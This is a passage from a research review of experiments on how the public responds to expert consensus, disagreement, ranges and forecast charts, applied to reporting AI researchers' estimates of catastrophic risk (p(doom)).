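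Even the gains in belief may not last. Kahan describes an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) in which Americans read about the consensus and immediately became more confident that humans cause climate change. Six months later, their answers no longer differed significantly from their original ones.

### What people infer about the scientists

When nearly all experts agree, they may have found the truth, or they may share a bias. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) examined which inference people draw, in an experiment with 2,545 Americans. The main results come from the 847 in the control group, who imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. At each level they rated how likely human-caused climate change was, how skilled the scientists were, and how likely the scientists were to ignore the evidence.

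Each extra point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on average. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11.

Learning that experts agree could make a perfectly logical reader both more confident in a claim and more suspicious of the field. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is true and, independently, a 50% chance that the field is biased. If the field is honest, she expects near-unanimity with probability 80% when the claim is true and 5% when it is false. If the field is biased, she expects it with probability 80% either way. On learning that 97% of the scientists agree, she should raise both her probability that the claim is true and her probability that the field is biased to 65%.

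A reader who starts out 90% sure that the field is biased should end up 94% sure of it and only 52% sure of the claim. She learns almost nothing about the climate from the message, because she expected a biased field to agree anyway.

This is compatible with the 27-country results, in which people with less trust in climate scientists responded more strongly to the message. Those results were about perceived consensus, and someone can accept that 97% of scientists agree and still think they are wrong. Distrustful people had also started with lower estimates of the consensus, so they had more room to raise them.

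About a quarter of Orchinik and colleagues' control group believed less in human-caused climate change at 99% expert agreement than at 50%, and 54% lowered their answer between 97% and 99%. They may have been suspicious of a result that looks too perfect, but about half would also lower their answer over such a small step if they were just placing a slider imprecisely.

People's perceptions of the scientists, mainly of their skill, accounted for 45% of the total effect on belief in the main sample, but for 40% and 9% in two others, so their importance is uncertain. The design may also exaggerate how much people respond, because people who answer the same question at five levels in a row can see what is changing. The slope of 0.24 is well above the 0.12 and 0.15 from the 2015 experiment, in which people saw only one figure.

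Other participants first read a paragraph about either the long history of climate science or the institutions that limit bias in it. The history paragraph raised belief by about 2.4 points out of 100 beyond the effect of the consensus figures. The institutions paragraph had no clear effect on belief, and neither paragraph did much to reduce perceived bias. Explaining how scientists reached their conclusion may therefore help more with a distrustful audience than citing a higher percentage, though a paragraph is unlikely to persuade anyone who suspects a conspiracy.

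### Smaller majorities and questions of policy

Experts on most subjects are less united than climate scientists. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) told some of 696 psychology students in New Zealand that only 63% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. These students' average estimate of the consensus fell from 79% to 67%, while the average estimate among students who saw the 97% figure rose to 92%. Both groups believed in human-caused climate change as much as the control group did.

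The students had weaker views about genetically modified food. A message that 97% of food scientists consider it safe raised perceived consensus from 57% to 87%, and average belief in its safety was 4.37 on a seven-point scale, against 4.02 in the control group. Kerr and Wilson chose 97% to match the climate message and say it is unlikely to be the true level of agreement. Consensus messages may have more influence where opinions are less settled, whether or not the number is right. A food message giving 63% changed neither measure, because the students who read it had already guessed 64%.

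These messages all concerned matters of fact. Whether to build more nuclear power plants is a policy question, and scientists who agree about the dangers can still differ about costs or values. In a 2026 experiment, 687 Americans were told that 65% of scientists favour expanding nuclear power, while 947 others were given a figure for Democrats or Republicans instead. Those given the scientists' figure raised their estimates of scientists' support by about nine points more than the others raised their estimates of the party's support. Participants who were more conservative raised their estimates less, the reverse of the pattern for climate change.

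Larger increases in perceived consensus went with less favourable views of nuclear power and less trust in scientists, seemingly the opposite of what the later steps of the gateway model predict. This may not be a backlash, because people who begin with the lowest estimates have the most room to raise them, and they may well have disliked nuclear power from the start. The researchers measured attitudes only after the message and had no group that saw no figure, so they couldn't rule this out. The experiment shows that people will accept a figure of 65%, but it is poor evidence on whether that figure changes their views about policy.

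### Competing messages outside the laboratory

Kahan also doubts that laboratory results apply to public debate. In an experiment, people read one message in private and answer questions minutes later. A post from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project explains that in public debate they hear rival messages over many years, in settings that keep reminding them which side their group is on. If those reminders make people defend their group's position, experiments without them will underestimate resistance to the message. Kahan notes that the country remained divided even though climate campaigners had publicised the consensus for more than a decade.

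van der Linden and colleagues conceded in 2015 that their experiment might overstate the effect in the real world. But they thought that past campaigns had failed because they reached too few people, while misinformation spread, and that repeated messages from trusted sources would do better. In their 2017 reply, they cited American data showing that awareness of the consensus and belief in human-caused climate change had grown together over six years. This fits their view, but anything that made climate change more prominent could have increased both.

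The evidence is weaker for Kahan's stronger prediction, that the message will drive political groups further apart. One experiment found such a backfire among Americans with strong free-market views, but some of the same researchers did not find it in a larger sample. In the 2019 replication, conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did.

Both sides accept that rival claims weaken the message. In experiments that van der Linden and colleagues cite, misinformation could cancel the effect of a consensus message, but warning people beforehand that someone might try to mislead them helped preserve it. Such warnings don't suit p(doom) estimates. Communicators can fairly warn the public about a campaign to invent doubts about climate change, but an AI researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 40% may both be sincere and well informed, so warning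 readers against either would mislead them.

### What AI researchers agree on

There is no consensus figure for AI catastrophe like the 97% for human-caused climate change, and a survey that asks for probabilities can't easily produce one. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, while 62% gave it less than 10%. A writer could accurately report either that most AI researchers see at least a one-in-twenty chance of disaster or that most put the chance below one in ten, and the cut-off they choose determines what the majority appears to think.

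Researchers agree more on some other propositions:

| Proposition | Share of respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI's role in spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% |
| Good long-run outcomes from AI are more likely than bad ones | 68% |
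| Making AI do what people really want is a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field | 54% |
| Slower AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic | 35% |

(The 77% comes from Severin Field's survey of 111 people, and the rest from Grace and colleagues.)

The 70% figure is probably the most useful for a message about risk, since it comes from a large survey and concerns something governments can act on. A truthful version would be "In a 2023 survey, 70% of the AI researchers who responded wanted society to give AI safety research more priority." It needs the date because of the survey's age, and the words "who responded" because of the low response rate.

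The sentence does not show that 70% of researchers expect a catastrophe or want strict regulation, since someone who puts the risk at 1% may also want more safety research. It is also a judgement about priorities, so in that respect it is more like the nuclear power message than the climate one.

The effect of the 70% figure on the public is hard to predict, although *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that consensus messages raised support for AI in two experiments. If people assume that few AI researchers care about safety, the figure will raise their estimate of agreement. If they already assume that 85% do, the figure will lower their estimate, as the 63% message did in New Zealand. Either change would make their picture of the field more accurate. Some readers may also suspect that AI researchers want more money for their field,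 and a higher percentage might only strengthen that suspicion.

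## Experiments on telling people that experts disagree

An accurate report on p(doom) has to tell readers that experts disagree, so experiments in which people learn that experts disagree are a better guide to such a report's effects than experiments with the 97% message.

### Two vague experts or two opposed ones

Two equally credible experts might both put the chance of an event between 2% and 18%, or one might say 2% and the other 18%. A reader learns about as much from either pair, because the midpoint and extremes are the same. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, compared reactions to these two kinds of message in three studies. People generally preferred the experts who agreed, even vaguely, and considered the conflicting experts less credible.

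Smithson calls this preference "conflict aversion" and suggests two reasons for it. A contradiction makes people doubt whether the sources are trustworthy. It also forces them to disagree with somebody, whereas accepting a shared range only requires them to live with uncertainty.

Conflict aversion was strong when the possible outcome was good. When it was bad, people split almost evenly between two experts who agreed on a vague estimate and two who gave conflicting estimates. When a bad outcome was very likely, they leaned towards the conflicting experts, perhaps because one of them firmly offered better odds. An AI catastrophe is a bad outcome, so these studies give little reason to expect that readers will prefer a vague consensus to conflicting p(doom) estimates. But the loss of credibility occurred whether the outcome was good or bad.

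Much of people's aversion to conflicting estimates may come from comparing them with vague ones. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a low certain payment and a higher uncertain one. They behaved the same way whether the uncertainty came from a vague range, such as 25–75%, or from one source saying 25% and another 75%. They overwhelmingly avoided conflict only when they chose directly between the two kinds of uncertainty. Newspaper readers normally see one version of a story, so they don't make that comparison.

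Insurance professionals also showed no clear conflict aversion. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 of them in the United States what they would charge to cover a home against a flood, hurricane or fire that would cost $100,000. In the scenarios, two risk-modelling firms either agreed that the annual probability was 1%, agreed that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%.

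For a one-year policy, the insurers charged on average 25% more when the firms agreed on the range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms contradicted each other. The gap between 25% and 30% could easily be due to chance. For fires, the insurers charged 8% less when the firms contradicted each other than when they agreed on the range. An earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), had found the conflict aversion that Cabantous and colleagues expected, so the evidence from professionals is mixed.

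Averaging may explain part of even the 25% increase. An insurer who averages 0.5% and 2% gets 1.25%, which raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $1,250, or by 25%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this, but they put the average expected loss at $1,125, which accounts for only half of that increase. Median premiums rose by at least 50%, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

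The insurers blamed their advisers mainly where they had expected agreement. Companies have extensive records of house fires, and when the advisers disagreed about fire, 44% of the insurers thought at least one had done its work badly, compared with 15% when both put the risk at 1%. Disagreement about floods and hurricanes didn't significantly change how often insurers blamed the advisers. Readers who don't expect anyone to know the odds of an AI catastrophe may likewise not blame experts for disagreeing.

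Baillon and colleagues (2012) found that when sources conflict, people give extra weight to those that express certainty. If this also applies to p(doom), very confident experts may have too much influence on readers. For example, a reader who hears 99.99% from one expert and 10% from another may settle on an estimate well above the midpoint.

### How much disagreement changes attitudes

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) provides the most recent pooled estimate, from 71 experiments with 62,895 participants. It separates disagreement among experts or findings from gaps in knowledge ("it remains to be seen whether this medication is effective") and from imprecision, which scientists usually express as a range or a probability. The table gives the average effects in Cohen's d, with statistically non-significant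 effects in brackets.

| What the message admitted | Perceived uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes and beliefs | Intentions to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.41 | (−0.08) | −0.12 | (−0.12) |
| Gaps in knowledge | 0.29 | 0.09 | (−0.05) | (−0.07) |
| Imprecision | 0.13 | (−0.06) | −0.15 | (0.04) |

Telling people that experts disagree made the subject seem more uncertain, as it should, and slightly weakened support for the message's claim. The effect on attitudes (−0.12) is about as large as the gain in belief from the 97% message. This estimate comes from ten experiments, and because Guo and colleagues combined attitudes with beliefs, it doesn't show whether people found the claim less likely or just less appealing.

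Gustafson and Rice (2020) had reached a more negative conclusion about disagreement in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. They reviewed 68 experiments without averaging the results, and counted an effect as negative if people believed a message less, trusted its source less or became less willing to follow its advice. Disagreement accounted for most of the negative effects and never had a positive effect on these measures. Admitting gaps in knowledge had mixed effects, while giving ranges and probabilities had only positive or neutral ones. The pooled figure of −0.15 for imprecision seems to contradict the finding on ranges and probabilities, but it comes from just three experiments.

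Gustafson and Rice list 17 articles as evidence that disagreement has negative effects, but in seven of them, the only negative effect on the whole sample was that people became less certain or thought that scientists were less certain. That response is mistaken if the message exaggerates the disagreement, as in some experiments on vaccines and climate change, but it is how an attentive reader should respond if experts really are divided.

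The effect of reporting disagreement also depends on the topic. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested disagreement alongside other kinds of uncertainty in an earlier experiment on 2,247 people. Reporting disagreement had some negative effects when the topic was climate change, but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

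Studies are difficult to compare because researchers rarely measure the same thing. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) identified 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. The pooled figures are therefore a better guide to the general size of the effects than to small differences between them.

### Small amounts of dissent and support for policy

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) described different levels of scientific agreement to 1,000 Americans. Even modest dissent made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume nearly all scientists agree unless told otherwise, so a growing consensus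 will not increase support until the sceptics are almost silent.

That inference fits poorly with people's own estimates of scientific agreement. The New Zealand students in Kerr and Wilson's experiment initially guessed that 79% of climate scientists agreed, far from unanimity. Perhaps people who hear nothing about a debate don't think about scientific agreement at all, and any mention of dissenters reminds them that the claim could be wrong.

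Reporting dissent doesn't always weaken belief, either. Kerr and Wilson's 63% message left belief in human-caused climate change unchanged. That experiment measured belief, not policy support, so it limits Aklin and Urpelainen's finding but doesn't refute it.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. According to Gustafson and Rice, Aklin and Urpelainen ran two experiments, with 3,331 participants in total, that varied the stated level of agreement, for example between 60%, 80% and 98%. More agreement increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who distrusted them, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. Reporting some dissent might make a message more persuasive to the second group.

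It is unclear which experts would count as dissenters on p(doom). Aklin and Urpelainen's participants all learned that some experts disputed that a problem existed, so the results are most relevant to readers who had assumed that every AI researcher expects disaster.

### One comment from each side

Journalists often show that experts disagree by quoting one from each side. This produces false balance when far more experts hold one view than the other. A natural remedy is to add a count of how many experts hold each view. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether people can still be misled when they have an exact count.

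In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement about economics and saw how a panel of leading economists had responded to it. Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The last column of the table shows the chance that two economists picked at random would have the same opinion, which is the sum of the squares of the shares holding each opinion. For the carbon tax, that is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%.

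| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed | Two share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

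The comments considerably reduced the agreement participants perceived on the first two issues, on which economists largely agreed, but had little effect on the last two. Participants who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the first two issues to guide government policy.

This was at least partly an error. Koehler also asked participants how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion. The answer depends only on the count, so reading a couple of comments shouldn't change it, yet people who read them again distinguished less well between the two kinds of issue. The comments didn't always give a strong reason for doubt. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

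Koehler suggests several reasons why the count did not fully correct the impression left by the comments. People find it hard to allow for how evidence was selected. In an older experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett, people who saw an interview with a cruel prison guard generalised from him to other guards, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. A pair of opposing comments may also encourage readers to divide experts into two sides, which pulls their estimates towards an even split. Or the conflict between the comments may make readers less certain about everything else on the page.

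A fourth possibility is that any uninformative comment dilutes the effect of the numbers. Koehler's three experiments on film reviews make this less likely. Participants saw how many favourable, mixed and unfavourable reviews a film had received, then estimated its overall score out of 100. Adding the best and worst reviews made people worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, while adding two typical reviews had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

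The extreme reviews distorted estimates modestly, lowering the average for acclaimed films by between 1.6 and 4.9 points. The largest drop occurred when participants had to rate each review first, which suggests that comments distort estimates more when people pay attention to them. A televised argument between two experts would presumably hold attention better than two sentences below a table.

Koehler gave everyone the count, so we can't tell from the experiments how much worse the effect of the comments would have been without it. Research on climate coverage suggests information about the consensus helps. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022), false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* adds that people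 gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement emphasising the broader agreement among experts.

In the economics experiment, quoting both sides did little harm where experts really were divided, which is somewhat reassuring for coverage of p(doom). But those economists chose from only three answers, whereas quoting two researchers from the extremes of p(doom) can hide the many in between. Reporting how many researchers gave estimates in each range would probably reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

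### How people explain disagreement

Readers judge a disagreement partly by who is disagreeing. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 320 participants in total, in which a scientific expert's claim was followed by an objection. Participants trusted the original expert more, and found the claim more believable, when the critic lacked relevant expertise. This is a sensible way to treat dissent, but readers can do it only if a report identifies the critic's field. Someone who sees "an expert" quoted on p(doom) needs to know whether that person is a machine-learning professor, a professional forecaster or an AI safety researcher.

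When both sides seem qualified, people need another explanation. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked 342 Americans about forecasts in seven areas, from politics in the next six months to the climate in fifty years. Each participant rated how much experts disagreed about seven of the 56 forecasts, how competent and how biased the experts were, and how complex and random the events were. The researchers then looked for the ratings that best predicted perceived disagreement:

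| Group | What went with more perceived disagreement |
|---|---|
| Lower scores on reasoning tests | Less competent experts |
| Higher scores on reasoning tests | More complex events, more random events and more biased experts |
| Little self-reported knowledge of the area | Less competent experts |
| More self-reported knowledge of the area | More biased experts |

People who thought they knew an area well were no more inclined to blame the difficulty of the subject. Self-reported knowledge was unrelated to the reasoning scores, so feeling informed and reasoning well seem to lead people to different explanations of expert disagreement. If the pattern applies to AI, readers who follow the subject closely may be especially likely to attribute an expert's high or low p(doom) to money or ideology.

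But Dieckmann and colleagues inferred people's explanations for expert disagreement from correlations across forecasts, rather than asking for them directly. Perceived disagreement could correlate with perceived incompetence because hearing experts disagree makes people doubt their competence, or because people expect less competent experts to disagree. Among participants with lower reasoning scores, perceived competence explained only about 11% of the variation in perceived disagreement.

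Surveys that ask people directly why experts disagree give less clear-cut results. In a survey by Johnson (2003) that Dieckmann and colleagues describe, 55% of Americans chose all three explanations offered for disputes about industrial risks: incompetence, self-interest and a lack of scientific knowledge. A Finnish study of disputes over food additives found that more educated people favoured self-interest as the explanation, while less educated people favoured the difficulty of obtaining knowledge. This differs from the American pattern, so it would be risky to tailor a message about AI to a reader's education.

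How people respond to scientific uncertainty may depend on their general ideas about science. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Rabinovich and Morton (2012) in which people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate research than people who saw it as the discovery of absolute truths. A short explanation of why experts differ might help the second group, but the researchers compared people who already held these views and did not try to change those views.

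### Paralysis or ordinary updating

Suppose a reader believes an expert who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20%, then learns that an equally credible expert puts it at 1%, and settles on about 10%. Given the thresholds in the earlier example, 15% for the pause and 0.5% for the safety tests, she should stop supporting the pause but keep supporting the tests. A researcher who asked only about the pause would see only the fall in support.

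Much of the fall in support that Aklin and Urpelainen observed could be updating of this kind. A fair test would include both a cheap and an expensive policy. Modest dissent should barely reduce support for a cheap precaution against a serious problem, so a large fall in that case would suggest that people were overreacting or had given up on the question.

Koehler's participants misjudged how far the economists agreed, but they still answered the questions. Some people also use disagreement to strengthen what they already think. In an experiment by Nan and Daily (2015), which Gustafson and Rice summarise, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents less supportive. Neither group was paralysed, but this doesn't seem like a neutral response to the evidence.

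Of the three signs of paralysis, dismissal of experts is the best studied. Guo and colleagues pooled experiments and found that disagreement had an average effect of −0.08 on credibility (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.02), so a large general loss of trust is unlikely. Some groups could still lose more trust than the average. Across all kinds of uncertainty, credibility fell by 0.15 in countries whose cultures are less tolerant of uncertainty, but most of those samples came from a single project.

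There is less evidence on fatalism, but it is more worrying. Gustafson and Rice's review includes an experiment by Jensen and colleagues (2017) in which 880 adults read about cancer research. Reading about disagreement made them more fatalistic about preventing cancer, while reading about gaps in knowledge had no significant effect. In an earlier experiment with 1,082 students, admitting a study's limitations reduced fatalism. Conflicting findings about diet are a good reason to be less sure which foods to avoid, but not to conclude that nothing prevents cancer, so this reaction looks like a mild form of paralysis.

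Guo and colleagues did not pool "don't know" answers, and feeling more uncertain is no substitute for them. Intentions to act are a better indirect measure of whether people give up on a question, since those who do should be less willing to act on it. On average, disagreement changed intentions by −0.12 (confidence interval −0.24 to 0). If many people had given up, intentions would probably have fallen further, but an average change this small could still include a minority who gave up entirely.

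## Experiments comparing single numbers, ranges and full distributions

A reporter describing expert disagreement can give readers a median, a range or every estimate. Researchers have tested such choices with figures on topics including unemployment, sea levels and COVID-19. They have measured beliefs and trust far more often than support for a policy.

### Adding a range to a number

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read only a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a vague warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

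*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports the same comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care, and some also read a range of 10% to 34% or a vague warning about uncertainty. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations.

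| Change compared with the figure alone | Range, four experiments | Range, 12 countries | Warning, four experiments | Warning, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.21 | −0.09 |

A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable if a reader had never considered that an unemployment figure might be uncertain. The range didn't reduce trust in the statisticians, which would have been harder to justify. This result also held outside the laboratory, in an experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians.

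Those figures described the present, whereas p(doom) concerns the future. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the United Kingdom either the past week's average daily deaths from COVID-19 or a forecast for the next week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding ranges had no clear effect on trust, but people didn't see the forecast as any less certain when it included a range. But in an earlier study that Kerr and colleagues cite, people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

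Readers also seem to have trouble telling a wide range from a narrow one. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, participants still found the figure about equally uncertain. Someone who reads that most estimates of AI risk fall between 1% and 20% may not notice that the top of the range is twenty times the bottom.

Giving a central figure along with the range may help preserve trust. In one of the experiments, reporting that unemployment had fallen "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly reduce trust in the number. Giving the range alone reduced trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

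### Ranges that leave something out

A range suggests that the truth probably lies inside it. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) examined how people respond when scientists admit that a range doesn't cover every possibility. According to Stanford News (2019), 1,174 American adults read a prediction of sea-level rise. Some read only the most likely rise, while others also read a worst case, or both a best and a worst case, such as "as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet".

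Howe and colleagues found that giving both the best and worst cases increased trust in the scientists, but giving only the worst case did not. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges could cause further, unpredictable damage.

A headline saying that experts see "up to an 80% chance" of catastrophe resembles a prediction that gives only the worst case, so adding the lowest estimate might make it more credible as well as fairer. But the true risk could lie outside the range of expert estimates, so the lowest and highest are not limits in the way that one foot and four feet are. Honest reporting has to include this caveat, even if it reduces trust somewhat.

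How experts express uncertainty also affects how people judge their advice. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) asked 4,806 people in 11 studies to forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones, but did not mind ranges or numerical probabilities. They did object when a confident adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people tended to be more willing to adopt an adviser's estimate if it came with a confidence interval.

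An AI researcher who says "between 2% and 20%" may therefore lose less credibility than one who says "I'm not sure, maybe 10%". But these results concern one person's uncertainty and don't show how people react when one researcher says 2% and another says 20%.

### Forecasts that agree, conflict or overlap

Smithson's studies showed that people often prefer experts who agree on a vague estimate to experts who contradict each other. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, Benjamin and Budescu (2018) also measured what people conclude from vague estimates and from conflicting ones. In their first study, 130 students read three pairs of forecasts of sea level rise at Californian ports over 50 years. Each pair covered the same 30-inch range.

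| The two scientists' forecasts | Average best guess | Average width of the range participants thought likely | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 10–40 inches | 25.9 inches | 23.3 inches | 4.28 |
| One says 10, the other 40 | 25.1 inches | 21.7 inches | 3.78 |
| One says 10–25, the other 25–40 | 25.2 inches | 20.1 inches | 3.98 |

Compared with a shared range, conflicting forecasts reduced participants' confidence by half a point but barely changed what they believed. The conflict also made no significant difference to the rise they said the port authority should plan for, which is close to a policy question. Participants were more inclined to insure a bet on their own estimate when the forecasts conflicted, but a second study with 937 people did not confirm this. These participants disliked the disagreement, but it did not stop them from reaching a judgement.

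In the second study, Benjamin and Budescu tested 30 other pairs of ranges. Participants rated overlapping ranges about as favourably as identical ones, but they rated ranges that touched or had a gap between them much like a flat contradiction.

Most surveys of p(doom) ask for a single percentage, which can hide overlap between experts' views. Suppose one researcher says 5% and another says 20%, but the first would accept anything from 1% to 15% and the second anything from 8% to 40%. Their ranges overlap from 8% to 15%, and readers who saw the ranges would probably perceive less conflict. That impression would be more accurate only if the researchers really were that unsure.

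### One line or many

Most debates involve more than two experts. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) showed Americans charts of real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Some charts had between two and 15 lines, each from a different research group. One had a single line for the median forecast, and another had a shaded band labelled as a 95% confidence interval.

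In the first experiment, 200 people rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. They trusted the band most. The median line scored 10.5 points lower than the band, nine-line charts 19.5 points lower, and two-line charts 35.9 points lower. Among the charts with several lines, trust rose with the number of forecasts and levelled off at about six to nine.

Participants also said whether they expected deaths to rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. Deaths fell by 32%, and the two most trusted charts, the band and the median line, were among the worst at leading people to expect a fall. Padilla and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between trust and performance. The evidence on performance is limited, because participants predicted only one outcome, and anyone who correctly read a median line that did not fall would have been counted as wrong.

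The "unsure" answers are more relevant to paralysis. In the second experiment, 49 of 99 people were unsure about the trend after seeing two forecasts, compared with 6 who saw the median line and 5 who saw the band. Fewer people were unsure when the chart had more forecasts. Quoting two experts may therefore be especially likely to leave readers unsure. Some participants may have been right to be unsure, since two lines give little information about what other forecasters think.

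Combining a summary with an outlier also caused confusion. When Padilla and colleagues added a best-case forecast to the band, 24 of 100 people were unsure, as were 20 of 100 when they added a worst-case forecast. A sentence such as "the median is 5%, but one expert says 99%" could confuse people in a similar way, though nobody has tested it.

People's trust in the band had little to do with whether they understood it. In a third experiment, 800 people saw the same chart with different labels. Average trust was 51 when the band was labeled a 25% interval, 53 for 50%, 70 for 95% and 67 for 99%. A label in plain words, such as "half of the researchers gave an answer in this range", might work better.

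Participants in the first two experiments mostly gave sensible explanations for why the forecasts differed. About 34% mentioned different models or assumptions, and 25% mentioned different data. However, 35 people thought each line covered a different state, although the forecasts were all labeled as national.

The format can also change how serious a risk seems. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 ways of charting the same death data on 2,549 people. Charts with six or more models raised people's estimates of the risk more than the other charts. A display of many p(doom) estimates might likewise make readers more worried than a median would, without necessarily making their beliefs more accurate.

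### Seeing the shape of expert opinion

The main argument for showing every estimate is that a range hides how the estimates are distributed. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, tested this on 480 Americans. Participants saw temperature forecasts as a shaded band, nine lines or 22 lines. Depending on the version, the forecasts formed a bell curve, were evenly spread or were split into two groups. Participants then chose the matching shape from several options.

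People generally did better with lines than with bands. When the forecasts were evenly spread, the estimated chance of choosing the right shape was 64 percentage points higher with 22 lines than with a band marking 95% and 50% intervals. People who saw bands often assumed a bell curve when there wasn't one.

Nine lines revealed two camps less reliably. When participants judged the forecasts for the final year alone, they recognised the split no better with nine lines than with a band. A reporter who picks a handful of experts could therefore hide a division as sharp as the one in the Council on Foreign Relations survey.

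Zou and colleagues drew the answer options in this experiment as lines, which may have helped people who had just seen lines. They did not measure trust or decisions, so the study supports showing individual estimates only as a way to convey how opinions are distributed.

People also treated the outermost visible mark as the realistic upper limit. In a second experiment, which recruited 900 people, more participants chose a lower limit when the outlying lines were very faint, though only 2% said they couldn't see the faintest ones. Fading an extreme p(doom) estimate would probably make readers take it less seriously, so a designer should have a better reason to fade it than that it is unusual.

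Reviewing earlier work, Padilla and colleagues note that people often read distributions more accurately from displays such as dot plots than from intervals or averages. Each dot in these plots typically stands for an equal share of the probability. If a chart of p(doom) estimates used one dot per expert instead, readers could easily mistake "three of ten experts" for "a 30% chance".

More detail can also reduce trust. *Vistrust* (2023) found that complex charts about COVID-19 and crop disease could lower trust and lead people to rely more on feeling. In *Striking a Balance*, Zou, Wu and colleagues ran experiments with 695 and 389 people to test a compromise in which charts combine some of the forecasts. One design helped people predict trends, but none was best on all 14 measures.

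No published experiment appears to have tested a full disagreement map, which shows cruxes as well as estimates, or an argument map that sets out experts' reasons. Reasons might help readers understand why the estimates differ, or might distract from them, as the comments did in Koehler's experiment.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see the same survey results as a median, a range, a dot display or a map. Researchers could then ask participants what they think experts believe, what their own estimate of the probability is (with "don't know" as an option), and whether they support a cheap precaution and an expensive one.

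### Combining numbers and words

Readers often see experts' views one at a time and have to combine them themselves. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) found in eight studies with 7,334 people that people typically average forecasts given as numbers, but often treat forecasts given in words as if each one added to the last.

In an example from *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022), two advisers both gave a stock a 60–69% chance of rising, and most people concluded that 60–69% was right. When both advisers instead called a rise "rather likely", many people thought it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" similarly push people towards "quite unlikely".

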